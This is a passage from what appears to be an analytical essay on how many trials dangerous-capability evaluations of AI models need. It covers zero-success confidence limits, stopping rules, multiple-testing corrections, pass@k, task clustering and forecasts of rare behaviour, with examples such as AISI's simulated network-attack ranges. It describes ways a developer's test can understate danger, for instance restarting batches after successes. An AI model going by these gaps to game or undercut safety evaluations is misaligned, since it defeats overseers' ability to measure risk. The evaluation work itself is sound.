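When a threshold sits in the middle of the range, no number of tasks can make a test reliably catch a model whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold. Luck decides which side of the line the model's score falls on. Suppose a developer tries ten tasks and treats the threshold as crossed if the model solves more than half of them. This test would catch a model with a true success rate of 50% only 38% of the time. A critic could cite that figure as evidence that the test is inadequate, but even with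 1,000 tasks it would rise to only about 49%.

So the critic has to choose a specific success rate above the threshold and calculate how often the test would detect a model with that rate. A model with a true success rate of 60% solves at least six of the ten tasks about 63% of the time, so the test misses it in more than a third of cases. At 80%, the test detects it about 97% of the time. Whether ten tasks were too few therefore depends on whether a model that solves 60% of such tasks is appreciably more dangerous than one that solves 50%. If it is, the developer could have raised the test's power to detect the 60% model to about 80% with 17 tasks, or to about 95% with 65.

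In the practice server example, it did make sense to ask about a rate of exactly 10%, because the decision rule was stricter than the threshold. The developer would have treated even one success as a crossing. A strict rule like this catches more of the dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 5%, half the threshold, would set it off 40% of the time. If the developer had required an observed rate above 10%, which means at least two successes in ten, it would have flagged a model at the threshold only 26% of the time and a model at twice the threshold 62% of the time.

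### Stopping early

A developer can set a rule for when to stop testing instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester calculates after every attempt how much better the results so far fit a dangerous model than a safe one, and stops once the difference is large enough in either direction.

Suppose a success rate of 10% would be dangerous and 1% would be acceptable. The tester starts with a ratio of 1. A dangerous model fails 90% of the time and an acceptable one 99% of the time, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The dangerous model is ten times as likely to succeed, so each success multiplies the ratio by ten. The tester clears the model if the ratio drops to 1/19 and flags it if the ratio reaches 19. These thresholds keep the chance of either mistake to roughly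 5%.

In the sequential test, a model that never succeeds passes after 31 attempts. One early success raises the total needed to pass to 57, and two successes in the first 19 attempts flag the model. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 61 to give the same protection against wrongly clearing or wrongly flagging a model. If the model's true success rate is 1%, the sequential test takes about 39 attempts on average, a little over a third fewer than the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average reduction at up to 40% when the capability is absent.

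This makes it harder for a developer to argue that adequate testing was too expensive. But it also means an authority can't judge a test only by counting attempts, because 31 attempts under a good stopping rule can provide as much evidence as 61 without one.

The developer does have to follow the rule. If it abandons the batch whenever the model succeeds, blames a glitch, and starts again, it will eventually get 29 straight failures even from a model that succeeds 10% of the time, after only about 200 attempts on average. Some statistical methods stay valid however often the tester checks the results and whenever they stop, but *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, shows that these methods detect real effects less often than a fixed test planned for the same sample size. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a simpler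 protection to engineers and computer scientists, which is to commit to the measures and cutoffs before running anything and then report every configuration, including the unfavourable ones. An authority with access to a developer's logs can check for abandoned batches.

### Testing for several capabilities

Developers usually test for several capabilities at once, and each additional test adds another chance of error. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five capabilities, the tester would allow a 1% risk of error on each instead of 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out this correction for capability tests, and a somewhat less strict one named after the statistician Simes.

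The effect of the correction depends on the presumption. If the tester presumes danger, the developer needs 44 straight failures on each capability to exclude a rate of 10%, up from 29. If the tester presumes safety, the correction helps the developer, because the tester needs five successes out of ten to flag any one capability, up from four. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports a simulation with 20 outcomes in which uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced that to about 5%, but found on average only 1.3 of the three real effects. Correcting for 20 capabilities is a textbook procedure, but a developer that did so while presuming safety would make its test much worse at finding danger.

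A tester who presumes danger also does not always need the correction. If the developer will release the model only after clearing it on all five capabilities, a model that is dangerous in one respect has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability. The correction matters when the developer publishes five separate negative findings and wants to be confident that every one is right. Without it, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 23%.

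### What the developer already knew

A confidence limit doesn't reflect what the developer knew before the test. Ten failures are more reassuring if last year's model couldn't begin the task and the new one is only slightly better at everything else, and less reassuring if an outside team has just elicited the capability from a similar model.

Kaur's method, which the first section applied to a set of 520 prompts, can take this into account. It compares the probability of a clean result from a dangerous model with the probability from an acceptable one. If the dangerous model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the acceptable one on 1%, the chance of ten straight failures is 35% for the first and 90% for the second. The ratio is 0.39, so the odds that the model is dangerous fall to 39% of what they were. Someone who began at even odds should now put the probability at about 28%, and someone who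 began at one chance in ten should put it at about 4%.

The acceptable odds of danger depend on how bad each mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. Reaching that threshold from even odds takes 49 straight failures, still comparing success rates of 10% and 1%. A developer with good grounds to start at odds of 1 to 10 needs only 25 failures, and one that can justify starting at about 1 to 39 needs only ten.

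This may be the most respectable defence of a small test. Statisticians have long made a similar case for using background knowledge when an event has never occurred. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% limits, which people adopt to be cautious, can backfire when they feed into later decisions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a developer tried its old model ten times and its new model 59 times, and neither ever succeeded. The upper limits are 26% and 5%. A developer that used these limits as estimates would think the new model was about five times safer, even though the results differ only in the number of attempts.

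One objection is that the developer picks its own starting odds, and a company that wants to release a model will tend to pick odds that favor safety. An authority can reasonably ask for the grounds for those odds, and for evidence that the grounds predate the test. Results from earlier models would be acceptable grounds, but not a general feeling that the model isn't very good at biology.

### An audit of eight test sets

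Kaur also examined what a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, could establish on eight widely used sets of test questions, including AdvBench (520 prompts), HarmBench (400) and StrongREJECT (313). If a model would respond harmfully 1% of the time, seven of the eight sets are large enough that a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. At a rate of one in 1,000, none of them is large enough. A model with that rate would produce a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, 73% on StrongREJECT, and 12% on the largest set, which has 2,100 questions. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take 2,995 prompts.

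The audit also shows that a test too small to compare two models can still be large enough to put a useful limit on one model's rate of harmful responses. If one model responds harmfully 1% of the time and another does so half as often, AdvBench has only about a 23% chance of showing a statistically significant difference between them. A developer would need some 3,700 prompts for each model to raise that chance to 80%. But if a single model gives no harmful responses on AdvBench, the upper limit on its rate is 0.57%, which is enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. A critic could therefore reasonably cite the 23% against a developer that had claimed its new model was no more dangerous than its old one, but not against a developer that had claimed only a rate below 1%.

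These results give little direct evidence about dangerous capability tests. The sets measure whether a model gives harmful or inappropriate responses, and one of them, XSTest, includes 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much. Kaur used only the size of each set and assumed the harm rates, and acknowledges that the exact percentages depend on those assumptions. But the same arithmetic applies to any test that counts attempts and successes, and a test with 20 or 50 attempts is far smaller than any of these sets.

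Outsiders often can't calculate the upper confidence limit because they don't have the counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful responses and trials. A developer could publish both figures and the upper confidence limit without running any more tests.

One success can matter more than any number of failures if the threshold concerns whether a model can do something at all. A tester who gets a working attack out of the model, and can repeat it, has shown that the capability exists, while failures can only put an upper limit on how often it appears. If the threshold concerns frequency, a single success may be reassuring. A model that responds harmfully 1% of the time should do so about five times in 520 prompts, so only one harmful response in 520 is evidence that the true rate is below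 1%.

### Capabilities too rare to rule out by testing

Ruling out a lower success rate takes more attempts. It takes 299 straight failures to rule out a rate of one in 100, and about three million to rule out a rate of one in a million.

The same problem came up years ago with self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, used the formula for zero events to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. When Kalra and Paddock made the calculation, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

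That assumes nobody dies. If the cars' fatality rate were 20% below that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that they were safer, which would take 225 years. Even then, the test would have only a 50% chance of showing it, because the calculation doesn't allow for bad luck. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, an 80% chance would take about 11 billion miles.

They still saw a use for test driving. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, and a few million miles would be enough to show acceptable rates of those. For deaths, they argued, developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety, and regulators would need rules that could change as the technology did. AI developers' existing tests of single skills can help in a similar way, because a model may show one skill far more often than it completes the whole attack. If the model almost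 never manages a necessary step, it can't complete the attack more often than that.

Kaur calculates the dangerous rate below which using larger question sets is no longer a realistic solution. Suppose a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, and wants a clean result only to halve the odds that the model has the dangerous rate rather than half that rate. If the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, the developer can't achieve even that. This threshold depends on the assumptions. It rises to about 4.6 in 100,000 if the clean result must cut the odds to a tenth, and 100,000 attempts is a very generous assumption for a cyberattack exercise that takes hours to run. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons capability is this rare, since the rates are largely unmeasured.

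Kaur recommends that developers state openly that clean results can't certify safety for capabilities below the floor, and explain what other evidence they are relying on. A skilled campaign of attacks may supply some of that evidence, but only if the developer knows how often the campaign succeeds against a model that has the capability. Developers can measure this by running the same campaign on a reference model known to be capable. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a campaign failed because the model is safe or because the attack was ineffective. Developers also have to count each campaign as a single trial, even when an expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt is adapted to the last reply.

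*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". A developer accused of testing too little might quote this in its defence and argue that no larger test would have proved the model safe either. That is a reasonable reply to the complaint about sample size if the rate that matters is one in a million, although it also undercuts any claim that the test had ruled the capability out. The defence is weak for the developer with the practice server, whose own threshold was one in ten, because nineteen more failed attempts would have let it exclude that rate under the conditions of its test.

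## One attempt or many

A model that fails 29 times in a row against the practice server might still get in 9% of the time. An attacker who tried fifty times at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. How dangerous a given success rate is depends on how many attempts the attacker can make and what the attacker loses when an attempt fails.

### Measuring success over several attempts

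Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

To estimate pass@k, a tester could run the task n times, count c successes, and put c/n into this formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, show that this estimate is biased. On average it comes out too low. They use another formula:

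pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so the whole expression is the share that contain at least one success.

If a model succeeds once in ten runs, its estimated pass@1 is 10%. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 126 leave out the successful one, so the model's estimated pass@5 is 50%. The biased method would give 41%.

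An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test but can be badly wrong in any one of them. If all ten runs fail, the formula gives a pass@5 of zero. But as the previous section showed, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% per attempt, which would make pass@5 78%.

The formula also works only when n is at least k, so a developer can't use ten runs to estimate pass@100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the measure, adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k. With ten runs, the estimate of pass@10 for a single task can only be 0% or 100%. The critique also objects to counting the test cases for one program as separate attempts. A developer would make a similar mistake if it ran its model once through a ten-step attack and counted ten attempts.

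The best settings for a test may also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. A developer that tunes its test for single attempts may therefore understate what a user could get from the model by trying many times.

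### An average score is not enough

Suppose a test has two tasks, and the model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at the first and never on the second. It has an 89% chance of solving the first task within ten attempts and no chance of solving the second, so its pass@10, averaged over both tasks, is about 45%. Putting its average success rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^10 instead gives about 65%, which is too high.

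The gap can be larger on real tasks. Chen and colleagues include three of their programming problems, which one version of Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. The average is about 0.36, which would give a pass@10 of 99% if it applied to every problem. Calculating pass@10 for each problem and then averaging the results gives 63%.

This shortcut always overestimates success across the whole set of tasks, because extra attempts add little or nothing on tasks that the model nearly always solves or never solves. A critic who knows only a developer's average score, and uses it to estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve, will therefore exaggerate the overall danger. The developer can correct the critic by publishing its results for each task. But this may not help the developer, because in the two-task example those results would show that an attacker who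 tries one of the tasks ten times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Repeating a test, and retrying an attack

Testers repeat a task either to estimate its success rate more precisely or to imitate a user who can keep trying. Ten runs might be enough for one purpose and far too few for the other.

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a developer that runs the task ten times has an 18% chance of seeing a success, while a user who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting one. If any one user could do the damage, the risk is the same with 100 users who make one attempt each, because there is an 87% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

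If the developer makes as many attempts as the user could, its chance of seeing a success rises to 87%. But if all 100 runs fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3%, and at that rate a user with 100 attempts would still succeed 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that the user's chance of success is below 10%, the developer needs about 28 straight failures for every attempt the user can make, or 2,844 for a user with 100 attempts.

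The argument applies only to runs that fail. If the model succeeds three times in ten, those ten runs are enough to show that a user with 100 attempts will probably succeed. To call a test inadequate because attackers would have more attempts than the developer made, an authority therefore also has to show that the developer relied on failures to conclude that attackers would fail too.

A developer that cites a negative finding as its reason for releasing a model without special safeguards can't also assume a safeguard when it estimates how many attempts a user will have. The developer may well notice somebody attacking the same kind of server 100 times and close the account, but it would then be relying on a safeguard.

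### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right measure of danger when a single success is enough to cause harm, a failed attempt sets the attacker back little, and the attacker can recognise a success. Breaking into a poorly defended network fits this description fairly well. The attacker can tell whether they have obtained the protected database, and software can make the next attempt straight away.

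Reliability matters more when failures have serious consequences. If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the attacker has only one attempt, and pass@1 is the better guide. Some harms also require repeated success. For these, engineers use pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. *Deep Dive*, a blogger's notes on an engineering post by Anthropic, describes pass^k as a reliability metric and pass@k as a "best case" metric. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^10 of only 35%. A framework that sets its threshold at 50% reliability already specifies which measure applies, so a critic can't fairly replace that threshold with a pass@100.

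Pass@k overstates the danger when a user can't tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues point out that the measure assumes an oracle, which picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. Their oracle was a set of unit tests, which automatically check that a program does what it should. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of their 164 problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to pick out a program that worked, but only 44.5% when they picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability.

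A novice who asks a model for a laboratory procedure is closer to the 44.5% case. If one of 100 procedures is correct, the novice has to find it, and trying each one could take weeks and use up materials. An expert friend or another AI model might help rule out the bad ones. Still, anyone who objects that a biology test allowed too few attempts has to explain how the user would have recognised the correct procedure, which is usually easy to explain for a cyberattack.

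### Ten runs against a simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in three of its ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps per run.

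If an attack succeeds in three of ten runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate goes from about 7% to 65%. That is a very loose estimate, and it would take about 80 runs to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points either way. Three successes are still enough to show that the model can carry out the attack. Even at the bottom of the interval, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

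A smaller test could also easily have missed the capability. If AISI had made only one of those ten runs, chosen at random, it would have had a 70% chance of seeing the attack fail. With five of the ten, the chance of seeing no successful attack would have been about 8%.

AISI gave some of the earlier models fewer attempts. It ran Claude Opus 4.5, for example, only five times at the full budget of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, so Mythos Preview may not have been the first model able to complete the attack, even though it was the first AISI saw do so. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps in ten runs, which makes it less likely that it failed to complete the attack only because of bad luck.

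In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs. The exact interval is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten runs, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

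In May, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts at "The Last Ones". The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported two in ten. With only ten attempts, one more or one fewer success changes the estimated rate by ten percentage points.

The ranges have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A failed run uses up only the attacker's compute, so pass@k is a natural measure for the range. On a defended network, defenders might shut the attacker out after the first few failures, so AISI's results can't be applied there directly.

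### How long is an attempt?

Counting attempts makes sense only if the length of an attempt is known. In a single run of 100 million tokens, a model can try an approach, see it fail, and try another many times. AISI found that performance on its ranges was still improving at that limit.

For its separate collection of shorter cyber tasks, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth every time. A tight cap therefore causes under-elicitation. More runs under the same cap won't fix this problem, which the European Code's rule on test-time compute covers directly.

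An alternative is to measure the resources spent on attempts instead of the number of attempts. METR (2026) reviews measures of ability based on curves that show how an AI agent's score and a human's rise with the money, tokens or time spent. With such a curve, a developer could, for example, define its threshold as breaking into the practice server for less than $10,000, whether the attacker spends the money on one long run or a hundred short ones. The developer would still need enough runs to estimate the curve.

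Developers' reports mix these approaches. The Future of Life Institute compared the published documents for eight models from 2025 against the European Code. Anthropic reported pass@5 for long-form virology tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI reported pass@12 for GPT-5 on cyber ranges and on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Google reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its tests of AI research ability, it reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each set totaling about 32 hours. For the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of such measures.

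These numbers are hard to use without the total number of runs (n), because pass@12 specifies only the number of attempts allowed (k). If a developer reports a pass@12 of zero on a task, the upper limit on the success rate is 22% if it ran the task 12 times and 1.5% if it ran the task 200 times. Even a perfectly measured pass@12 may be a poor guide to a persistent attacker's chance of success. At a success rate of 2% per attempt, pass@12 is about 22%, while an attacker with 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

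### Estimating success rates too low to observe

When success is very rare, direct testing becomes impractical. If an attack has four stages and the model passes each one 10% of the time, it will complete the whole attack on average once in 10,000 runs. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways around this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*.

Their milestone method divides a task into stages and starts the model at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones. The tester then multiplies the stages' success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. In the example, ten runs at each of the four stages would produce about one success per stage, so 40 short runs would roughly estimate a success rate of one in 10,000.

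Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks that models could solve often enough to measure directly. Using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, they made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. When they counted a complete run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval for just one task. It fell outside the interval for seven of the ten when they counted any run that reached the right final answer, and the method consistently underestimated the true rate because the models had found other routes to the answer.

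Phuong and colleagues' other method is for tasks that the model can't complete even with milestones. At each step the model generates several continuations, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. Each choice multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the rank of the chosen continuation. This factor is one half even when the expert picks the model's first choice, so a model that needed no help in ten steps would get an estimated success rate of about one in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little relation to the true rates and were always too low.

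Both methods therefore err toward understating the danger. The models in the experiment are long out of date, but the errors come from the methods, so testing newer models would not remove them.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what a milestone test can establish about an attacker with many attempts. The answer depends heavily on what a failure erases. If every failure sends the model back to the start, it has to pass all k milestones in a row, and its chance of completing the task within B attempts is roughly Bp^k when p, the success rate at each milestone, is small. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster as B increases. (An attempt here is one try at one milestone.)

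They apply this to a published result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Suppose an authority wants 97.5% confidence that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If failures erase all progress, the forty failures provide that confidence for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the model keeps its progress, the same failures provide that confidence for only ten attempts. An attacker who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so ten may be the more accurate figure for many cyberattacks.

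Even the smaller figure depends on assumptions that the test doesn't check. One is that there is no other route to the goal, which Højmark and colleagues found to be false for many of their tasks. Another is that the model does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, even if it has learned from earlier failures.

Another approach is to forecast pass@k for large k from a smaller number of runs per task. Researchers commonly plot pass@k for the values of k they can measure and extend the curve, assuming it follows a power law. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise this because the points on the curve all come from the same runs, and because the power law may hold only at values of k beyond those measured. They instead model how success rates vary between tasks with a beta distribution,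 a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and calculate pass@k from it. They also use more of their runs on the hardest tasks, which matter most when k is large. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of the older methods when checked against 10,000 actual runs per task.

A developer whose model never succeeded couldn't use this forecast to make up for a small test. If every run on every task fails, the best-fitting distribution puts every success rate at practically zero, so the forecast is practically zero for 100 attempts or a million. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that each attempt at a task is independent and has the same chance of success. For a user or model that reads the error message and tries something better, the forecast would usually be too low.

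In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) can start from a test without any successes because they calculate or estimate the probability that each prompt produces a particular harmful output, even if that output never appears. They take the ten highest probabilities, fit a straight line to them on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend the line to predict the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

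In one comparison, they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for specific harmful outputs, the average error was a factor of about 50, but it was only about 1.5 in a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method, and they stress that underestimates are the errors that give developers a false sense of security.

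A developer usually has access to the probabilities that this method needs, so it could not easily claim that a hundred failed prompts were the only evidence it could have used. But the experiments covered short pieces of text and multiple-choice questions, and nobody can read the probability of a 32-step network attack from a model in the same way. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use, and that people don't adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

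## Too few tasks, and tasks that are not independent

Suppose the developer with the practice server builds four more servers, each with a different flaw, and runs its model 200 times against each of the five. All 1,000 attempts fail. If the results were independent, the upper confidence limit would be about 0.3%. But most of the attempts are repeats against the same five servers. The developer knows that the model hardly ever breaks into those servers, but it has learned very little about whether the model could break into a sixth.

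Counting servers makes more sense here. If the model could break into 45% of all servers of this kind, and the developer had picked five at random, there would be a 5% chance that the model couldn't break into any of the five. A thousand failures are therefore compatible with a model that can break into almost half of the servers the developer didn't test.

### Tasks as a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. The average score is then subject to two kinds of luck. The tester may happen to draw easy or hard tasks, and the model may do unusually well or badly on the tasks drawn. With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

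(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance in success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Making more attempts per task shrinks only W/K, while adding tasks shrinks the whole expression.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, gives an example in which success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Making two attempts at each task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and making six cuts it by five-ninths. More attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds. On these figures, a thousand attempts at five tasks give a score with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 13 percentage points. One attempt at each of fifteen tasks gives the same standard error.

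How much this matters depends on what the developer claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider confidence interval because it has to account for the choice of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

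A thousand failures are excellent evidence that the model can't break into these five practice servers, but thresholds concern what a model could do to real targets. A negative finding is therefore nearly always a claim about generalized accuracy.

### What a hundred attempts are worth

Ten attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as do answers to questions about the same passage. Statisticians call a group of related results like this a cluster. The ordinary standard error treats every result as independent, so Miller recommends a clustered standard error instead.

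To calculate it, the tester takes every pair of results within a cluster and multiplies the amounts by which the two differ from the overall average. The tester adds up these products, divides by the square of the number of results, adds the squared ordinary standard error, and takes the square root:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

Here n is the total number of results, s_ic is result i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. If the results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

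The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

For planning a test, there is a simpler formula. If each cluster has m results and the correlation within clusters is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of results divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The correlation is 0 if two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if the model always gets the same result on a given task. For ten tasks with ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is

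100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

A thousand attempts at each task would raise the effective sample size only to 20. To reach 100, the developer would need 55 tasks with ten attempts each, or 100 tasks with one attempt each.

If all hundred attempts fail, the upper confidence limit is about 3% when the correlation is 0. When it is 1, the developer really has only ten results, and the limit is 26%. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 10% if success rates vary between tasks along a beta distribution. (Putting 18 into the formula for straight failures gives 15%. Effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when nothing succeeds.)

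A developer whose model never succeeds can't estimate the correlation from its own test, because every result is the same. The clustered standard error is also zero, so it doesn't help. The developer has to use a correlation from elsewhere, such as a stronger model's results on the same tasks, and explain why it thinks that correlation applies to its own model.

### Tasks that share a source

Different tasks can also form a cluster. If ten practice servers all run the same faulty software, testing a model on all ten may provide no more evidence than testing it on one.

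*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics questions with many variants of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 questions and checked how much a small model's score varied from draw to draw. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the questions came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% confidence intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

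Sharing a source doesn't always reduce the effective number of tasks so much. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and found that results on tasks from the same project had little in common. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set. A critic who points out that a developer's tasks share a source therefore also has to show how similar the results on those tasks are.

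The developer can often estimate the effect of clustering in advance. Using results from ten earlier systems, Qiu predicted to within 3% how much clustering would increase the spread of a typical new system's scores, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Individual systems varied more. A company that has tested several generations of models on similar tasks has the data for such a forecast before it tests the next one. The forecast is less useful for a test that counts success over many attempts. On GSM-Symbolic, corrected intervals for pass@16 contained the true score only 76% of the time when the questions came from ten templates.

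### Tasks that someone picked by hand

These formulas all assume that the tester drew the tasks, or at least the clusters, at random. That is impossible for most dangerous capabilities. Nobody has a list of every possible cyberattack to draw from, for example. Testers choose tasks they can build, grade and run safely, and these may be easier or harder than the ones an attacker would face.

The confidence interval accounts for random variation in which tasks are drawn, but not for systematic error, such as a tendency to choose unusually hard puzzles. Adding fifty more tasks chosen the same way won't correct that error.

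Choosing tasks deliberately can also improve a test. When Qiu took five programming tasks from each of eight projects, the scores varied slightly less than with 40 random tasks, because the selection covered most of the projects every time. In MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, but 99% of the time when Qiu held the mix fixed. A developer that lists the main types of attack and tests some of each can reasonably claim to have done better than choosing tasks at random, if its list is good.

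A developer could also avoid relying on sampling. If its five servers are the easiest of their kind, a model that fails against all of them will probably fail against harder ones too. But the developer needs evidence that they are the easiest for a model, and human judgment of difficulty is a poor substitute. When NIST's researchers estimated how hard the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were for 22 models, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

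### Error bars for small tests

The usual 95% interval for a score s on n independent tasks is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve, but averages of small samples may not.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this formula on simulated results, for which they knew the true success rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks). Even with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it less often. They advise against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred data points.

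The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over true rates of every size. The formula is least accurate for rates close to zero, which dangerous capability tests often measure. If a model fails every task, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which rules out any chance of success even after only ten tasks. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails all of ten independent tasks 35% of the time, so at that rate a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 65% of the time.

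Better methods are easy to use. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts the normal approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is another option.

| Method (two-sided 95% interval) | No successes in ten | Three successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% |
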